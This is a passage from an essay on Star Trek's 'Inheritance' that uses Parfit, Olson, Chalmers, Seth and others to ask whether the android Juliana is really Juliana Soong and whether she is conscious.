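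1. a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits connects them, with many direct links from one day to the next;
2. the chain has the right kind of cause;
3. nobody else has such a connection to the earlier person.

The android's chain of memories is intact. According to Stobie, the human Juliana's memories were copied before her death, when she was already in a coma, so the copy probably includes everything she ever consciously experienced. A few days passed between her death and the android's activation, but a patient who wakes from a coma also resumes her life after a gap.

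The cause is more doubtful. People ordinarily keep their memories because the same brain goes on working. Synaptic scanning doesn't work that way, and it is hard to call it reliable when Soong tried it without knowing whether it would work. Parfit thinks this doesn't matter. He argues that if an unreliable treatment happens to cure a patient, the cure is as good as any other.

The claim looks even easier to accept within *Star Trek*. Grech (2013), in *Brain and Dualism in Star Trek*, argues that the franchise usually treats the mind as separable from the body. In the last episode of the original series, for instance, Kirk and a woman exchange bodies, and Spock says that whatever makes Kirk himself is now in her body. But Kirk's mind moves from one body to another, whereas Soong copied Juliana's mind and left the original where it was.

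### If the human Juliana had recovered

Suppose the human Juliana had come out of her coma after Soong switched on the android. Two women on Terlina III would remember the elopement, and both would feel guilty about leaving Data behind. The human Juliana would be the woman who married Soong, since all she did was wake up. The android could not be that woman too, because the two could argue with each other about which of them was Juliana, and so would be different people.

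So in this version the android is not Juliana, even though she has the same parts and memories as in the episode and Soong made her in the same way. If she is Juliana in the episode but not here, who she is depends on whether a patient in another bed lives or dies. Parfit's third condition, that nobody else has the same connection, implies this result but doesn't make it less strange. Bernard Williams had raised the problem in the 1950s with a man who wakes up claiming to be Guy Fawkes and seems to remember Fawkes's life. If that can happen to one man, Williams said, it can also happen to his brother, and they can't both be Fawkes.

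Parfit's own example is close to what happened on Terlina III. *Thought experiment 12* (Edmonds, 2025) retells the story of a man who travels to Mars by a machine that scans his body, destroys it and builds a replica at the other end. One day he tries a new model that leaves the original alive. A technician then tells him that the scan has damaged his heart and that he will die within days, while his replica on Mars stays healthy. The human Juliana was also dying while a healthy copy of her was being made, but she was unconscious, so nobody could tell her.

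Parfit thinks the man should face his death with relative indifference. He argues from another case, in which surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. If only one transplant succeeded, most people would say the patient had survived. If both succeed, he can't be identical with both survivors, and picking one would be arbitrary. But each has everything the single survivor would have had, and the success of the second transplant can hardly make the first amount to death. Parfit concludes that psychological connection matters rather than identity, and a person can have that connection with a replica.

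The officers Data consults can't easily reject this. Edmonds notes that *Star Trek* fans disagree about whether the ship's transporter moves a traveller's own matter or builds a copy. If it builds a copy, then Picard, Crusher and Troi have all gone through something like Parfit's machine many times and thought of it as travel. In "Second Chances", broadcast six months before "Inheritance", they also meet a second Riker, produced by a transporter accident. The crew accept both Rikers as genuine, and Troi falls for the one she has just met. That case is easier, though, because both Rikers are human and neither is obviously the copy.

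Parfit's view gives Soong's sentence its most defensible reading, that the android is not strictly Juliana but has what matters. But Parfit was asking what people have reason to want for their own future, whereas Soong wanted his wife back. A woman facing death might accept a replica as a way of going on, but her husband may still have lost her. Soong seems half aware of this. He says that "as far as she knew" he was her husband, a qualification he wouldn't have needed if he were sure she was Juliana.

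### The view that Juliana was an organism

Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each person is a living organism and lasts as long as that organism does, whatever happens to their memories. The human animal in your chair has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. Olson concludes that you are that animal, because otherwise there would be two thinkers in the chair and you would have no way to tell which one you were.

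On this view Soong is wrong. The organism that married him died on Terlina III, and no part of it is in the android, who came into existence when he built her. Olson's verdict also stays the same whether or not the human Juliana recovers, which is an advantage over psychological continuity. But his theory has a consequence that most people find very hard to believe. If surgeons moved the thinking part of Juliana's brain into another body, he would have to say that she stayed behind, unable to think, while someone else woke up remembering her life.

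Soong's view is a minority one among philosophers. In the survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), about 54 per cent leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and about 27 per cent towards the view that the person survives. Someone can believe that psychological continuity makes a person the same over time and still doubt that a copy in a new material is that person.

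If the majority is right, the android Juliana would have to learn not only that she is an android, but also that the girlhood, the elopement and the work on Lore and Data all belong to someone else. She then isn't Data's mother either, and is more like a younger sister, because Soong built her after him. This makes the truth much more frightening than Soong allows.

But it would also clear her of leaving Data behind, the worst thing she believes she has done. Nobody in the episode suggests that telling her the truth might bring her some relief. Parfit's view is less comforting, because if she has inherited everything that matters about Juliana, she may have inherited some responsibility too, although he thinks responsibility can weaken as the psychological connection does.

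### "She left me"

Soong's only evidence that the copy was faithful is that the android left him, as he is sure the human Juliana would have. DeCandido accepts this in *Inheritance* and credits it to Soong's skill.

The android's decision to leave Soong is weak evidence that she is Juliana. Nobody can check what the human Juliana would have done, and the only witness is Soong, who built the copy and wanted it to be her. Leaving also didn't require any trait peculiar to Juliana. She could not stand the isolation on Terlina III, and many neglected wives would have left. If Lynch is right in *Inheritance* that Soong must have made the recording before she left, then Soong was predicting her departure rather than reporting it. The prediction came true, which is some evidence, but an observant husband could have predicted the same of almost anyone he treated that way.

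Data confirms that Soong and Juliana O'Donnell travelled to Mavala IV, but Soong was on that trip and could have written the android's memory of it himself. It would be much better evidence if the android remembered a private detail of Juliana's girlhood that Soong had never heard and that a record on Earth or an old friend could confirm. That would show that the scan had carried over the human Juliana's memories.

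Even a perfect match would show only that the two women were alike, not that they were the same person. If the human Juliana had recovered, Soong would have had two wives, and both might have left him.

### The tests from "The Measure of a Man"

Soong and the crew all assume that the android Juliana has feelings, whoever she is. *Star Trek* had examined that assumption about Data four years earlier, in the hearing over whether the scientist Bruce Maddox could dismantle him. Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness as the three requirements for sentience. In *Data and the nature of sentience*, the forum user Entropia reproduces the exchange in which Picard questions Maddox about them.

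Maddox defines intelligence as the ability to learn, understand and cope with new situations. The android Juliana showed this ability in her quick work during the drilling.

Maddox defines self-awareness as being conscious of one's existence, actions and ego. Data meets this definition by explaining that he is taking part in a hearing that will decide whether he is a person or property, and that his life may depend on it. Juliana could give just as good an account of herself, except that she is wrong about what she is made of. That mistake does not count against her self-awareness. Aristotle was self-aware even though he thought the brain's purpose was to cool the blood, and Locke defined the self as a conscious thinking thing, "whatever substance made up of". Even if Juliana is wrong to believe she was the one who left Data behind, she can't be wrong that she feels guilty about it.

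The shutdown program is a better objection. Someone could have corrected Aristotle, but when Juliana learns she is an android, she shuts down and forgets it. Some stroke patients can't recognise that one of their arms is paralysed, however often a doctor shows them, and neurologists regard this as a failure of self-awareness. Juliana has a similar blind spot, but it covers only one subject. She knows her own thoughts, wishes and actions as well as anyone does.

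The hearing never settles whether Data is conscious. Caddy writes in *‘The Measure of a Man’ and Defining A.I. Consciousness* that Picard proves all three criteria, but in the dialogue he claims only two and asks what Data would be if he met the third. Neither Maddox nor the judge, Phillipa Louvois, has an answer. In her ruling, quoted in WikiTrek's *The Measure of a Man*, Louvois admits that she doesn't know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one herself, but says she must give him "the freedom to explore that question". The android Juliana lacks that freedom because she doesn't know there is a question to explore. Louvois was ruling on whether Data could be dismantled, but her reasoning also applies to Juliana and favours telling her that she is an android.

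Riker, whom Louvois had ordered to argue against Data, removed Data's forearm and switched him off in front of the court. He called Data "a collection of neural nets and heuristic algorithms", according to TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*. Juliana loses an arm and blacks out at the foot of the cliff on Atrea IV, which repeats Riker's demonstration almost exactly. Robert Scheerer directed both episodes. Neither event shows whether the android is conscious, since a surgeon can also remove a human's arm and an anaesthetist can make a human unconscious.

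Data's clues have the same limit. Juliana's patterned blinks reveal who built her, but human blinking is mostly automatic too and tells an observer very little about what a person feels. Her identical viola performances are more troubling, because a human player's mood and tiredness affect the music, and the lack of variation might suggest that Juliana has no moods. But she may be automatically repeating a performance she once worked out, while still listening to the music and enjoying it. Her conversation is varied, and the story of Lal upsets her as it would upset a human grandmother.

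Her tears are not straightforward evidence either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024) that when a designer gives a machine an outward sign of feeling because it will impress humans, the sign is weak evidence, since the machine would show it whether or not it felt anything. Soong gave Juliana tear ducts so that she would pass for human, but what makes her cry came from the human Juliana's brain. How much this strengthens the evidence depends on what the scan copied. If Soong copied the way her whole brain worked, the android's grief has the same source as a human's, but if he copied only her memories and wrote the rest himself, it may still be mimicry.

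### Does a mind need a living brain?

Sung, in *Living Well Beyond the (Dr. Ira) Graves*, imagines recording the activity of a human brain and reproducing it in an artificial one, and asks whether the result would really be thinking. Functionalists answer yes, provided that the artificial brain works in the same way. Chalmers gave their best-known argument in 1995. Applied to the human Juliana, it runs like this:

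1. Replace one of her neurons with an artificial part that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did.
2. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she behaves as before.
3. Repeat this until no neurons are left.
4. If only living brains can be conscious, her experience must have vanished somewhere along the way, either all at once or gradually.
5. It is hard to believe that swapping a single neuron could put it out. But if it faded, she would at some point be insisting that Handel moved her as much as ever while she felt almost nothing, and she would be sincere and clear-headed in saying so.

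Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he thinks the fully artificial brain would be conscious. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turn this outlook into a practical method, without claiming that functionalism is true. They list the features that each of several scientific theories of consciousness suggests looking for in a machine. One is a "global workspace", through which the specialised parts of a mind make information available to one another. La Forge could have looked for one while he had Juliana's head open. Finding it would have made her consciousness more likely without proving it.

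The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes the opposite side in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues that a brain can't be divided into software and hardware as a computer can, so there may be no program to extract and run on something else. He also thinks consciousness is rooted in the processes that keep an organism alive. On his account, emotions arise as the brain predicts and regulates the state of the body, and that regulation extends down to the chemistry by which cells sustain themselves. He would therefore reject the first step of Chalmers's argument, because an artificial part that only passed on the right signals would not do everything a neuron does.

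Seth doesn't rule out conscious machines. He thinks they become more plausible as they more closely resemble brains and living things. No machine on the Enterprise looks more alive than Juliana, but her vital signs and ageing are fake. Unless something in her really has to keep itself going, Seth's view counts against her having feelings.

A third position is that consciousness is an illusion even in humans. Paul Smart, a University of Southampton researcher whom Caddy interviews, holds this view and thinks a machine would need only to believe it was conscious to be in the same position as everyone else. Juliana has never doubted that she is conscious, so she would meet this standard. But most people would say that an illusion of pain hurts, and anyone who agrees will still want to know whether Juliana's does.

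Functionalism is more convincing if the scan copied how Juliana's brain worked, because Seth has not shown which part of being alive produces feeling, or why nothing else could produce it. The episode doesn't show how much the scan copied, so the crew can't be sure she is conscious.

If she feels nothing, there is no one to deceive. Troi's fear that the truth would devastate her is groundless, and it doesn't matter whether she hears it from someone kind, as Crusher wanted. Data would probably feel nothing either, since his brain is no more alive than hers. The crew would still be deceiving Pran, who would go home with a wife who had never loved him.
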